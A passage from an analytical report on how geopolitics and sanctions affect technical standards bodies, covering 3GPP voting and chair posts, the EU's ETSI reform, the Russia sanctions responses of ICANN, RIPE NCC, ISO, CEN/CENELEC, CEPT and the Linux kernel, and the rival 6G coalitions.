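Lenovo probably supported polar codes before the backlash, which broke out on Chinese social media in May 2018, about 18 months after the working group had settled the question. Lenovo said then that it had already backed them in the later round of 2016. If so, the backlash did not change any position on 5G, and 3GPP's choice stood.

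Liu Chuanzhi, Lenovo's co-founder, wrote that "Chinese companies should be united and must not be provoked by outsiders". According to Defense One, he also promised never again to vote against China's preferred standard. After that, a Chinese company choosing between two technical proposals had to consider how its choice would look at home as well as which proposal was better.

This is good evidence of public pressure, but weaker evidence of state pressure. Nothing in the account shows an official telling Lenovo how to vote, though a company in China might vote as the government wanted without being told. It is also only one case, and nobody seems to have checked whether Lenovo or other Chinese companies opposed Huawei less often after 2018. Researchers could check this because contributions usually name the companies that support them.

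Suppliers may also face commercial pressure. CircleID (2018) argued that Nokia and Ericsson did not dare oppose the three Chinese operators, which had over a billion 4G subscribers and bought more equipment than anyone else. That is plausible, but the article gives no example of a supplier changing its position, and its writer had seen no evidence that Chinese influence had made the standards better or worse.

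3GPP could reduce the pressure on companies by keeping more of their positions private. It already uses secret ballots for contested elections, but it holds secret technical votes only in exceptional cases, if the group decides to. One drawback of secrecy is that outsiders could no longer see which companies vote together. And because 3GPP settles most questions through open negotiation, secret ballots would protect companies only in the rare cases that reach a vote.

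### What the counts show

American officials have worried most about leadership posts. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that Huawei and China Mobile employees in leadership positions might steer 3GPP towards their own companies' technology. By October 2021, China held the most chair and vice chair posts, with 20 to America's 12 and South Korea's seven, according to SESEC. China also had the most members, 185 of 764 (24%).

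Counting by country makes China look stronger relative to Europe, whose companies are spread over many countries. The number of people a country sends also matters. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* compared attendance with chair posts at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group. In all three, the Chinese share of chairs was well below the share of attendees, and most attendees were still Western. But Huawei sent more people than any other company and, like other large companies, held more than its proportional share of chairs. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm also held many posts at 3GPP.

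Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied whether people become chairs because of their own qualities or because of their employer. They collected 202,451 attendance records from 2,720 meetings of 3GPP between 1999 and early 2019, and more than 108,000 from the IETF. They compared people who became chairs with others who could have, accounting for experience, technical contributions and patents. Experience and expertise mattered most in both bodies. Working for one of the leading companies significantly improved a person's chances at the IETF, but not at 3GPP.

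This is surprising, because people are supposed to take part in the IETF as individuals. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's explicit balancing of company interests may leave more room for merit. But the result doesn't show that companies cannot buy influence. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* reports that Huawei has recruited far more people with experience in standards bodies than any other company. A company that hires experienced engineers will win posts because of their experience, and a statistical model will attribute those wins to the engineers rather than to the company. The research centre behind the study also receives money from Qualcomm and Intel, among others, and the data end just before Huawei's listing.

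The consultancy Strategy Analytics found that Huawei contributed most to the 5G standards overall, but Ericsson held the most chairs and Nokia had the highest share of its papers approved (IEEE ComSoc, *Strategy Analytics*, 2020). Three years later, another consultancy still ranked Huawei first, with 43,753 contributions and 15,266 approvals, or about 35% (IEEE ComSoc, *ABI Research*, 2023). These totals are a crude measure, because a correction to one paragraph counts as much as the design of a new radio channel.

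In a student thesis, *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*, Xu (2025) tried to correct for this in Release 18, one batch of 3GPP specifications. Xu sorted proposed changes into four levels of impact, using a language model to help label examples and then training a smaller model to classify the rest. China still led among countries, and Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson led among companies. But the United States often had more influence through posts such as chairs than its technical contributions would predict. That doesn't make American chairs biased, any more than having many chairs would make Chinese ones biased, though it does suggest that concern about who holds the posts should extend to both sides.

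### Before and after May 2019

*The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem* (Chen, 2023), a dissertation on how the restrictions on Huawei affected international standard-setting, provides the best evidence on what the listing changed. Chen expected the measures to protect American companies, but found that they reduced those companies' influence on standards relative to Huawei's. The restrictions limited what Americans could tell Huawei, but not what Huawei could propose. The finding also fits BIS's own later account that American companies had gone quiet when listed companies were in the room.

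Chen's *Who steps into the void?* tracked proposals from 67 companies, excluding Huawei and American firms, across 535 3GPP meetings. A company gained influence if its technology could replace American or Huawei technology, or if it had worked with both sides and could carry information between them. American export controls may therefore have helped suppliers in third countries.

Chen also found that companies turned towards partners from their own country, which the dissertation calls "huddling". Domestic partnerships carried less political risk and gave companies more leverage with their governments. This may be the most worrying finding for a single shared standard, because if companies increasingly prepare proposals with domestic partners, they will arrive at meetings as blocs even though no rule has changed.

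The other figures are too rough to show a change. Before the listing, CircleID quoted a Chinese trade publication that put China's voting power above 23% and its share of contributions at 30%. In 2021, China's 185 members made up 24% of the total. Voting power and share of membership are different measures, and neither figure suggests that Chinese companies left or joined in large numbers. Any comparison of the years before and after 2019 also has to separate the listing's effect from that of the pandemic, which moved 3GPP's meetings online in 2020.

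3GPP kept open access, because Huawei continued to attend and anyone can still download the specifications. Its rules still give members an equal say by applying the same vote cap to every company, but for about a year American members could not speak as freely as the others. 3GPP partly kept its independence in making decisions. No government removed a member or dictated a specification, but American law limited what some delegates could say, and public anger in China affected a company's voting decisions.

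3GPP's single shared standard has held up best. In October, Montojo (2026) reported in *Building the 6G standard* that 3GPP had settled on 5G technology as the foundation for the 6G radio link. Montojo is an executive at Qualcomm, which has more reason than most American companies to want a rival to Huawei's designs. Qualcomm is still working on the common specification, even though the United States launched a 6G initiative with its allies this year.

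### The EU takes some votes away from companies

While 3GPP was looking for ways to limit large companies' votes, the European Union took a different approach at ETSI. Companies from any country can join ETSI, including Huawei and Qualcomm, and in some decisions members' votes depend on how much they pay. The European Commission often asks ETSI, or its sister bodies CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support EU law. If the Commission accepts a standard, products that meet it generally count as complying with the law. Foreign companies with large votes could therefore help decide what European law meant in practice. In early 2022, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the organisations representing whole countries.

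The EU changed its standardisation regulation in December 2022. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of the national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN, may now take certain decisions.

- They decide whether to accept the Commission's request.
- They approve the new projects needed to carry it out.
- They adopt the finished standard, and later revise or withdraw it.

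CEN and CENELEC already consisted of national organisations, so the change affected ETSI most. Companies can still propose text, draft the standard and argue over it in ETSI's committees.

The change ended equal say for ETSI's members on these decisions. It treats companies alike, since Ericsson lost its vote along with Huawei and Qualcomm, but national organisations can still vote. It also treats countries unequally, because China and the United States have no national organisation among the voters, though a foreign company's European subsidiary may be able to join a voting national organisation and help form its position.

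There is a reasonable case for reserving these votes for national organisations. The standards have legal effects in Europe, and few people would expect a foreign company to vote on European law. National organisations also hear from consumers and small firms that could never afford a large vote at ETSI. But they may know less than the companies about a technical question, and companies that write a good standard can now see it fail without having a vote. ETSI also lost some of its independence, because the EU's legislators chose who could take decisions inside a private association. Other governments could use the same argument to reserve votes for themselves.

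The new rule does little damage to 3GPP, because it applies only to standards that the Commission has requested, and 3GPP writes its specifications without waiting for a request. If the Commission did ask for a standard based on one of them, the national organisations could refuse to adopt it in Europe, but they could not change the version that China and the United States use.

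## Sanctions on Russia and bodies outside the United States

RISC-V International moved to Switzerland to reassure members who were nervous about American law. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of neutrality for bodies in Europe, because the European Union joined the United States in imposing sanctions, and many members wanted Russia out. It also tested whether a body can stay neutral by limiting itself to narrow technical work.

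### Ukraine asks for Russia's domains

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the names and numbers that let computers find each other online. It is a California nonprofit, so it is a useful comparison with the European bodies.

Four days after the invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic equivalent) and .su (left over from the Soviet Union). He also asked for help revoking the security certificates of websites in those domains, and for root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg to be shut down. His letter and the reply appear in OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022). Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda sites had made the atrocities possible, and that without them people would find reliable information elsewhere.

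Revoking .ru would have done the most damage. To look up a .ru site, a computer first needs to know which machines hold the list of .ru names, and the root servers supply that answer. If ICANN had deleted the .ru entry, lookups would have begun to fail worldwide as stored copies expired. Independent Russian journalists' sites and hospital booking pages would have become unreachable along with state television's sites.

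ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused the request on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties inside the country concerned, and that its agreed policies do not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. He added that independent operators run the root servers and other companies issue the certificates. He argued that acting on one country's request about another would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. Olive (2022) repeated to ICANN's community leaders, in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, that ICANN could not act unilaterally against a country.

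Marby was right that ICANN had no power over the certificates. His answer on the root servers was incomplete, because Fedorov had listed the internet address of a root server that ICANN operates. ICANN also manages the contents of the root, so its own policy kept it from deleting .ru. But the argument about trust is a good reason to keep that policy. If ICANN had deleted .ru, every government would have had to wonder whether its own domain was safe, and some would have started building a separate root.

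American law did not push ICANN the other way. According to Digital Watch's *OFAC updates Russia General License for telecoms, issues alert on sanction evasion*, an OFAC general licence allows transactions incidental to telecommunications with Russia, including internet services.

Ukraine may still see one of the three domains removed. www1.ru's *USSR to Leave the Internet* (2025) reports that ICANN has told the Russian operator of .su that it plans to retire the domain by 2030, under its general rule for country codes removed from ISO's list. The Soviet Union's code was removed in 1992, so a Russian could reasonably ask why ICANN waited more than thirty years.

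ICANN was less detached about the election for head of the ITU, the UN telecoms agency. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN meeting venue “insensitive and hurtful”*, Marby publicly denounced the Russian candidate's platform. ICANN had its own interest in the election, since some governments have long wanted the ITU to take over part of ICANN's work.

### An address registry under Dutch law

RIPE NCC, an association in Amsterdam, keeps the register of internet addresses for Europe, the Middle East and Russia. Its members are mostly network operators. Ukraine asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the right of all its Russian members to use their addresses.

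RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, condemned the attack but wrote that neither its community's policies nor Dutch law gave the association a mandate for such a step. He doubted that it would have much immediate effect on Russian traffic, because operators decide for themselves whose traffic to carry. The step would also have made the register less useful to Ukraine's supporters, who could no longer have used it to identify and block Russian traffic. Holen promised that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses if the war stopped them from paying.

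RIPE NCC could refuse a foreign government's request, but it had to obey EU sanctions. Fragkouli (2023), in *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*, explains which sanctions affect it. Some ban particular products and services for a whole country, but none of these cover RIPE NCC's work. Others freeze the "economic resources" of listed people and organisations and forbid anyone to provide them with more. These freezes affect RIPE NCC because the Dutch foreign ministry had decided that internet addresses count as economic resources.

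This problem predated the war. RIPE NCC had learned that two members in Iran and one in Syria were believed to be on the EU's sanctions list. It asked the Dutch government for a permanent exemption from all EU sanctions but did not get one. By the end of 2021 it had published its first report on sanctions. CENTR's *How to protect the neutrality of address stewards in Europe* (2021) reported that most of RIPE NCC's community favoured a general exemption.

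RIPE NCC responded by freezing the registration of a listed holder's addresses without restricting their use. If the EU lists a Moscow bank that holds 256 addresses, the bank's website stays online and the addresses stay registered in its name. The bank cannot get more addresses or transfer the ones it has, but if it is a member, it keeps its membership contract.

In 2022 the EU exempted resources that are "strictly necessary" for electronic communication services from its financial sanctions on Russia. RIPE NCC asked the Dutch authorities whether this covered internet addresses, and in May 2023 they confirmed that it did. According to RIPE NCC (2026), the number of confirmed sanctions cases fell from nine at the end of March 2023 to two in July. The report doesn't explain the fall, but the exemption may be the cause, since the Dutch confirmation came between those dates. If so, RIPE NCC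 had kept some holders frozen for most of a year after the law stopped requiring it.

In July 2026, RIPE NCC had restrictions on 41 holders. It had confirmed that 25 were under sanctions and had frozen their registrations. The other 16 were "on hold", meaning that they had not cooperated with its checks or could not produce the documents, so it treated them as sanctioned.

| Country of registration | Frozen | On hold |
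|---|---|---|
| Iran | 21 | 11 |
| Belarus | 3 | 0 |
| Russia | 1 | 3 |
| Syria | 0 | 2 |

The four Russian holders have 1,024 of the roughly 4.8 million older-style (IPv4) addresses under restriction, and none of the four is a RIPE NCC member. Iran accounts for nearly all the rest, most likely because the EU included a telecoms exemption in its Russian sanctions but not in its Iranian ones. RIPE NCC applies the same procedure to everyone, but the results depend on exemptions made by EU legislators, so an Iranian network ends up worse off than a Russian one.

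The screening also affects people who are not under sanctions. By July 2026 it had produced 2,172 alerts, and RIPE NCC had closed 2,021 of them without a freeze. Sanctions law allows no grace period, so a holder whose name resembles one on a sanctions list cannot get or transfer addresses until staff have checked the match.

RIPE NCC has no duty to follow American sanctions, but it checks OFAC's list because Dutch banks pay attention to it. A match can stop RIPE NCC from invoicing a member or receiving the member's payment. Being based outside the United States therefore protects a body less if it needs a bank account.

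Ukrainian critics think RIPE NCC has been too neutral. Ukrinform's *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, from Ukraine's national news agency, accuses the registry of breaking EU sanctions by continuing to serve the administrations that Russia set up in occupied territory. It also says Russia uses addresses seized there for cyberattacks and disinformation. The legal charge is hard to judge without knowing which organisations the EU has listed. But a registry that doesn't take sides over seized addresses in practice favours whoever holds them.

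### What the standards bodies did

ISO and the IEC, the two global standards federations in Geneva, kept Russia as a member and paused the work it led. In *Message from the ISO Secretary-General* (Mujica, 2022), dated 8 March, Sergio Mujica told members that ISO had postponed all technical meetings under Russian leadership "in agreement with our member in Russia". The IEC's secretary-general, Philippe Metzger, wrote that the Russian committee had agreed to suspend the technical work in which it had a leadership role. Russian experts could still attend committees led by other countries.

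Members then wanted to know whether they could legally attend meetings with Russians, and Germany's DIN reported many queries. Mujica (2022) replied on 22 March that ANSI, the American member, had advised that taking part was lawful as long as the process stayed open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information. European Commission officials had indicated informally that experts could take part even when Russians were present, because ISO meetings could count as multilateral or regional meetings. Beyond that, members had to assess the sanctions in their own countries. The letter does not cover Swiss law, although ISO has its seat in Geneva and Switzerland had adopted the EU's sanctions.

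Some members wanted ISO to go further. Pump Industry reported that Standards Australia urged both bodies to condemn the violence and support the pressure on Russia. But ISO does not appear to have suspended Russia. That September, the head of the Russian standards agency led a delegation to ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi, according to Gostinfo (2022). It is less clear when, or whether, the Russian-led committees resumed meeting.

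CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies in Brussels, acted faster and went further. Their joint Presidential Committee began voting by correspondence on 2 March and decided unanimously the next day, according to CEN and CENELEC (2022). The committee suspended their cooperation agreement with the Russian agency, their agreements with the Belarusian one, and pilot projects on lifts and lighting with a standards council of former Soviet states. Suspending the Belarusian agreements would cost the two bodies about €44,700 in 2022.

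The staff then removed the affected experts' access to documents and online systems, and asked committees to exclude any Russians or Belarusians who took part informally. The staff had to clarify in a second message that experts from Armenia, Kazakhstan and other members of the post-Soviet council could stay, because their countries had separate agreements. Ukraine was in that council too. By November, CEN and CENELEC (2022) had agreed to make Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova affiliates, a step towards full membership.

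Russia had never been a member of CEN or CENELEC, so it had no vote there. Its experts lost their access and could no longer follow or comment on European drafts.

ETSI does not appear to have published a decision of its own on Russian members, so its response is harder to establish. CEN and CENELEC resolved to inform it of theirs. The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), which founded ETSI in 1988, held the clearest European vote. National regulators use CEPT to coordinate matters such as radio frequencies. According to Access Partnership's *CEPT has Suspended Russia and Belarus* (2022), it had 46 member countries, and Russia had belonged since 1994. The decision published by WIA (2022), the Australian amateur radio society, records 34 responses in favour of suspending Russia and Belarus and one abstention. The suspension took effect on 18 March and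 has no end date. Either country needs a two-thirds majority to return, so a little over a third of the members could keep Russia out long after the war.

### The Linux maintainers

Linux is software rather than a standard, but engineers from rival companies write its core, the kernel, together, and much of the world's computing depends on it. Maintainers look after particular parts of the kernel and review other people's changes to them, and a public file called MAINTAINERS lists their names.

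On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior developers, proposed removing about a dozen people from its MAINTAINERS file. Most had Russian email addresses. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". The drivers they had maintained stayed in the kernel, according to heise online's *Linux*.

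Other developers objected to the wording before anyone knew the rule. Uytterhoeven (2024), a maintainer, called it "very vague" and asked the project to spell out its rules, since it works in the open. Semin, one of those removed, wrote in *Official statement regarding recent Greg’ commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin* that he had asked a senior maintainer for the reason and got none.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, made matters worse by blaming "Russian trolls" for the complaints and refusing to reverse the change (Torvalds, 2024). He also wrote that the requirements were "not just a US thing". Cai (2024), a contributor, replied that people were upset because nobody would say which requirement applied, and because Torvalds treated individuals as if they were their state. Cai added that hardly anyone minded the project obeying the law.

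On 24 October, Bottomley (2024), another kernel developer, disclosed the legal reason by publishing the lawyers' advice. Under that advice, people cannot be in the MAINTAINERS file if their company is on OFAC's SDN List, is subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or is owned by a listed company. The "documentation" meant proof that a person did not work for such a company, and Linux Foundation lawyers would check it. Bottomley accepted that the project should have been more transparent. The project's website administrator had meanwhile said that the maintainers' employers were on both US and EU lists, which may be what Torvalds meant.

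The rule therefore depended on a person's employer rather than nationality. The project had not explained this when it removed a group of people with Russian addresses, so many onlookers understandably concluded that nationality was the reason.

Three months later, the Linux Foundation, the American nonprofit that supports RISC-V International, published fuller guidance in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). The guidance acknowledges that OFAC has not made clear how sanctions apply to open-source or standards work, and it relies on the exemption for "informational materials". Under that reading, a maintainer may judge, change and use an unsolicited fix for a memory bug from a developer at a listed company. The maintainer should not discuss the fix with the sender or help the sender improve it, because that could count as providing a service. A driver that makes the listed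 company's own processor work with Linux would probably be a problem even if it arrived without any discussion.

This distinction causes much more trouble for a standards body than for a software project, because a maintainer can accept a patch without discussing it, but a committee reaches agreement by talking. BIS has allowed two-way discussion of low-level technology in standards work with Huawei since 2020, and with many other companies on its Entity List since September 2022. An engineer from Huawei can therefore debate a draft with the committee, while one from a Russian company on the SDN List could, on the Linux Foundation's reading, only submit one.

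### Publishing the rule first

During the dispute, a kernel developer, Wunner (2024), called RIPE NCC a better model because it had been open about its obligations and seemed to have done only the minimum that the law required. RIPE NCC already had a documented sanctions procedure when the war began, as Nick (2022) told its mailing list on 2 March. A Russian operator could read what would happen to its addresses if the EU listed it, and could see from the quarterly reports how many holders RIPE NCC had frozen and in which countries. The IETF's published policy on screening registrants serves a similar purpose.

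RIPE NCC had some advantages over the Linux developers. It had been dealing with listed members since 2020, and its government would answer its questions. The Linux developers had only their lawyers' reading of rules that OFAC had not explained, and Bottomley's message suggests that they needed permission to publish that reading. They did have time to prepare, though. In December 2024 geert, probably Uytterhoeven, wrote in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?* (2024) that the organisers of an invitation-only summit had apparently presented the rationale three months earlier. He was still waiting for a public statement, a documented process and an apology to the people removed.

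Doing better would have taken little effort. In March 2025 the developers of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, also removed maintainers. In the change itself, Bennée (2025) named the two Russian organisations, Yadro and ISPRAS, and linked to their entries on OFAC's list.

A published rule would probably not have kept the Linux maintainers in their posts. But it would have let them prove beforehand that they did not work for a listed company, and let everyone else check that the project applied the rule to all such companies. Bottomley thought the risk of abuse was low because it would be hard for anyone except Kroah-Hartman to remove a maintainer on these grounds, but that reassures only people who trust Kroah-Hartman.

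### What decided each outcome

| Body | Open access | Equal say | Independent decision | One shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| RIPE NCC | Kept, but listed holders get no new addresses | Kept | Lost over sanctions | Kept |
| ISO and IEC | Kept | Reduced while Russian-led work was on hold | Mostly kept | Kept |
| CEN and CENELEC | Lost for Russian and Belarusian experts | Russia had no vote | Mostly kept | Little change, as Russia never had to adopt their standards |
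| CEPT | Lost for Russia and Belarus | Lost for Russia and Belarus | Kept, as the members chose | Unclear |
| Linux kernel | Anyone can use the code, but listed companies' staff can barely take part | Lost for those staff | Lost over sanctions | Kept |

RIPE NCC had to follow EU law because it is based in the EU. Linux is not a company, but US law affected it because it depends on people and lawyers in the United States. In both cases the law restricted what particular recipients could get. The EU restrictions covered IP addresses because they are worth money and RIPE NCC hands them out. The lawyers' reading of US law covered Linux because reviewing someone's code might be a service to that person's employer. An ISO committee gives its participants much less that a regulator could call a resource or a service, which may be why officials were relaxed about it. But its members had only informal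 assurances, and a stricter reading of the law could have stopped them from taking part.

The law explains much less of what CEN, CENELEC and CEPT did. CEN and CENELEC told their committees that the suspension was "in line with" EU measures, but within three weeks Commission officials were telling ISO that experts could keep working alongside Russians. EU law probably did not require CEN and CENELEC to exclude the Russian experts. Their members wanted to exclude them, and CEPT's members also made their own decision, by a vote.

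ICANN and RIPE NCC had a good reason to refuse Ukraine's requests because their mission is technical, and their rules gave no other government a vote. CEN and CENELEC are just as technical, but they still acted once their members agreed. A higher voting threshold might prevent that, though moving the headquarters would not. CEPT suspended Russia and Belarus with 34 votes, about 74% of its membership, so both would have kept their places if suspension had needed the 80% that RISC-V International requires to change its regulations.

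## Coalitions and rival standards outside the common body

A strict voting rule can keep a member from losing its seat, but it cannot make governments use the body's standards. A government can require a different technology by law, reserve radio frequencies for it, or lend money to one supplier's customers. The standards body then keeps meeting under the same rules while others settle the important questions. This happened with mobile networks around 2000 and with Wi-Fi a few years later. Several governments are now coordinating outside 3GPP on sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks, which companies expect to sell from about 2030.

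### TD-SCDMA and the third generation

In the 1990s the ITU wanted a single worldwide standard for third-generation (3G) networks. European and Japanese companies backed a radio design called W-CDMA, and 3GPP wrote its specifications. Qualcomm and other American companies backed CDMA2000, and a second partnership, 3GPP2, wrote the specifications for it. In late 1998 members of the US cabinet complained to the European Commission that European policy was shutting CDMA2000 out. Ericsson and Qualcomm fought over the patents until settling in March 1999. In 2000 the ITU approved both designs, along with China's TD-SCDMA and two others. The ITU had followed its rules and treated every sponsor equally, but it had given up on a single standard.

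Datang, a Chinese state-owned company, developed TD-SCDMA with the German firm Siemens. W-CDMA networks mostly send and receive on separate frequencies, while TD-SCDMA uses a single frequency and switches rapidly between sending and receiving. 3GPP added TD-SCDMA to its specifications in 2001, but operators outside China showed almost no interest in it.

The Chinese government held back 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first commercial 3G network opened, partly to give TD-SCDMA time to mature. It then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave W-CDMA to China Unicom and CDMA2000 to China Telecom. As a result, China Mobile's customers had fewer phones to choose from. Unicom began selling the iPhone in October 2009, but China Mobile didn't sell it until January 2014.

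The dispute ended with 4G. Qualcomm abandoned its own 4G design in 2008, and CDMA2000 operators such as Verizon moved to LTE, the 3GPP standard. 3GPP wrote LTE in two closely related versions. One sends and receives on separate frequencies, and the other alternates between sending and receiving on a single frequency, as TD-SCDMA does. China Mobile could therefore adopt the common standard with the kind of frequencies it already had, and manufacturers could support both versions with one chip. China probably benefited from its spending on TD-SCDMA, because its companies came to the LTE negotiations with experience and patents that they had lacked ten years earlier.

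### WAPI

The original security system for Wi-Fi was easy to break, and in 2003 the IEEE was still working on a replacement, 802.11i. That May, China published its own replacement, WAPI, as a national standard. Later that year, it made WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold in China, with a final deadline of June 2004. WAPI's encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with one of a small group of Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors.

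Intel announced in March 2004 that it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply with a Chinese requirement to use WAPI, China's own wireless security design. Three members of the US cabinet wrote to Beijing, and in trade talks that April China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely and submit WAPI to the international standards bodies. In 2006 the national members of the joint committee of ISO and the IEC approved the rival design, 802.11i, and rejected WAPI. China protested that the process had been unfair.

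The ISO/IEC vote on WAPI changed little inside China. Around 2009, Chinese regulators began approving phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Manufacturers, including Apple, added WAPI support, though hardly anybody uses it. ISO and the IEC followed their rules throughout and ended up with one international standard. But trade officials had already decided the most important question, whether China would enforce WAPI against imports.

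### Washington's 6G coalitions

In a December 2025 memorandum, *Winning the 6G Race*, President Trump made it US policy to lead the world in 6G by advancing American interests in the international standards bodies and by finding a large block of radio frequencies that other countries will also use for 6G.

Most of the memorandum concerns frequencies, which 3GPP does not control. Trump told officials to study how to move federal users out of the 7.125–7.4 GHz band. He also told the State Department to build a coalition of companies and foreign governments behind the US position on one agenda item at the ITU's World Radiocommunication Conference. At the conference, governments agree on which services may use which frequencies. The next one is in Shanghai in 2027. According to IANS's *US senators warn of China threat to 6G* (2026), two senators warned in October that China could gain an advantage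 in shaping the rules unless the administration quickly appointed a delegation leader.

The Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT), which Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded in 2023, focuses on the technology itself. In its March security principles, GCOT (2026) calls for networks whose components verify each other before sharing data, and for backup timing in case satellite signals fail. It expects 6G to support encryption that resists quantum computers from the first day, such as the algorithms of the US standards agency NIST.

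GCOT also wants operators to be able to mix radio equipment from several suppliers from the start of 6G. This depends on the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that builds on 3GPP's specifications to define interfaces between the parts of a base station. GCOT fears that if these interfaces come much later than 3GPP's specifications, the first 6G equipment will tie operators to a single supplier. In *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*, Ericsson estimates the possible delay at three to six months and expects it to have little effect, but Ericsson sells complete networks, so it has less reason to worry.

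GCOT addresses these requests to the existing bodies, and China Mobile helped found the O-RAN Alliance. Export controls have caused trouble there too, as when Nokia briefly stopped its technical work in 2021 because three Chinese members were on the Entity List.

### The Call to Action

The largest coalition is the Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) launched on 27 July 2026. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said that American and allied leadership in 6G required "a dramatically different playbook" from 5G (NTIA, 2026).

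Twenty-five governments signed the Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines, Norway, Albania, Costa Rica, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay and twelve EU members, including France, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Nokia, Ericsson, Samsung and Qualcomm are all headquartered in these countries. Spain, the Netherlands and Poland did not sign. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* also notes that India, Taiwan, Vietnam and Mexico are absent, and argues that a secure supply chain needs such manufacturing countries.

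The signatories do not mention China. They refer to "like-minded nations" and the danger of "high-risk" infrastructure. Much of the discussion at the launch event was about "trusted" vendors, which Fierce Network's *US calls on allies to rally around 6G* interprets as "not China".

NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* contains few promises about standards bodies. The signatory governments agree to a timetable and to avoid duplicating the work of the industry-driven bodies, but each government remains free to take its own position towards those bodies.

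| Deadline | What the governments intend to do |
|---|---|
| Late August 2026 | Name contacts and list the relevant companies and academics |
| Late October 2026 | Consult the industry, identify barriers to 6G leadership, and meet to compare findings |
| Late January 2027 | Discuss informally how to support 6G supply chains over the long term, and start considering how to include 6G in national strategies |
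| Late July 2027 | Meet in person, review progress and choose priorities for the following year |

Within the same twelve months, the governments will also "explore" working with industry, through the standards bodies, to "shape and promote global 6G standards" that fit their common vision. They will explore closer cooperation among their trade and development finance agencies to help other countries install secure 5G and 6G equipment. None of this obliges a signatory to back a proposal or buy from anyone.

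People in the industry disagree about what the Call means for 3GPP. ATIS, 3GPP's American partner, welcomed it as a commitment to keep relying on industry-led global bodies. Chris Boyer of AT&T said at the launch event that his company wanted to set the direction of 6G now instead of waiting for things to emerge from places like 3GPP, although he added that 6G standards would be international by definition. According to MeriTalk, Roth had already said that the effort would promote a software-based model of 6G over an older hardware-driven one, a choice that 3GPP's members would normally make by arguing over contributions.

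### The Chinese reply

Chinese state media treated the Call as a repeat of the campaign against Huawei. The fullest reply was 中国新闻网's *5G没拦住中国，美国又想在6G上使绊* (2026) ("5G didn't stop China, and now the US wants to trip it up on 6G"), which the state agency China News Service published on 2 August. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology alliance, told the agency that Washington was again using "security" as a pretext to hold back China's telecoms industry and would certainly fail. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, argued that networks exist to connect people, so a network that cut China off would be incomplete. He also said the United States could hardly build 6G without Chinese patents.

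Lan Xinzhen made the argument more calmly in *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026), an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review. Lan wrote that multilateral organisations shape telecoms standards, so "no small coalition can unilaterally dictate" what 6G looks like. Many developing countries want cheap infrastructure and do not want to choose sides, and splitting the standards would raise their costs.

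Chinese officials have been more conciliatory. At a conference in Shanghai in November, Wen Ku, who chairs CCSA, 3GPP's Chinese partner, credited unified standards from 3G to 5G with making equipment much cheaper and connecting billions of people. He wanted 6G to continue in the same way, according to *China ranks among global leaders in 6G patent applications* (2026), a Xinhua report. But 3G was only partly unified, since China's own operators ran three different 3G systems.

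### What China's standards policy aims for

Within China, the state decides which standards exist and which are compulsory. The Standardisation Law, revised in 2017, distinguishes compulsory national standards, which mostly concern health, safety and security, from recommended ones, and formally allows industry associations to publish their own. The government can still promote the use of a recommended standard by writing it into procurement rules or, as with TD-SCDMA, by assigning it to a state-owned operator.

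China also wants its companies to take part in international standards bodies. The same law commits the state to promoting participation in international standards work and to adopting international standards where they suit Chinese conditions. In a 2021 national plan, the government set a target of converting more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025. Some cities pay companies that lead the writing of an international standard. American critics see these payments as a way to flood the committees with weak proposals. The payments may have that effect, but they also reward Chinese engineers for working in the common bodies.

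China's experience with WAPI, its national wireless security standard, probably helped teach it the value of seeking international approval for its standards. Under WTO rules, members are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a purely national standard can be challenged as a trade barrier, while one approved by ISO is much easier to defend.

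China's 6G plans can serve both the common 3GPP standard and a separate Chinese alternative, and the government does not need to choose between them yet. The industry ministry and eight provincial-level governments have started a joint pilot programme, and the ministry wants a set of self-developed 6G technical solutions, services and devices by 2029, according to China News Service. The first 3GPP specifications for 6G are due the same year. "Self-developed" could mean Chinese products built to 3GPP's specifications, or technology that China could fall back on if work on the common standard collapsed.

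### Whether 6G is splitting

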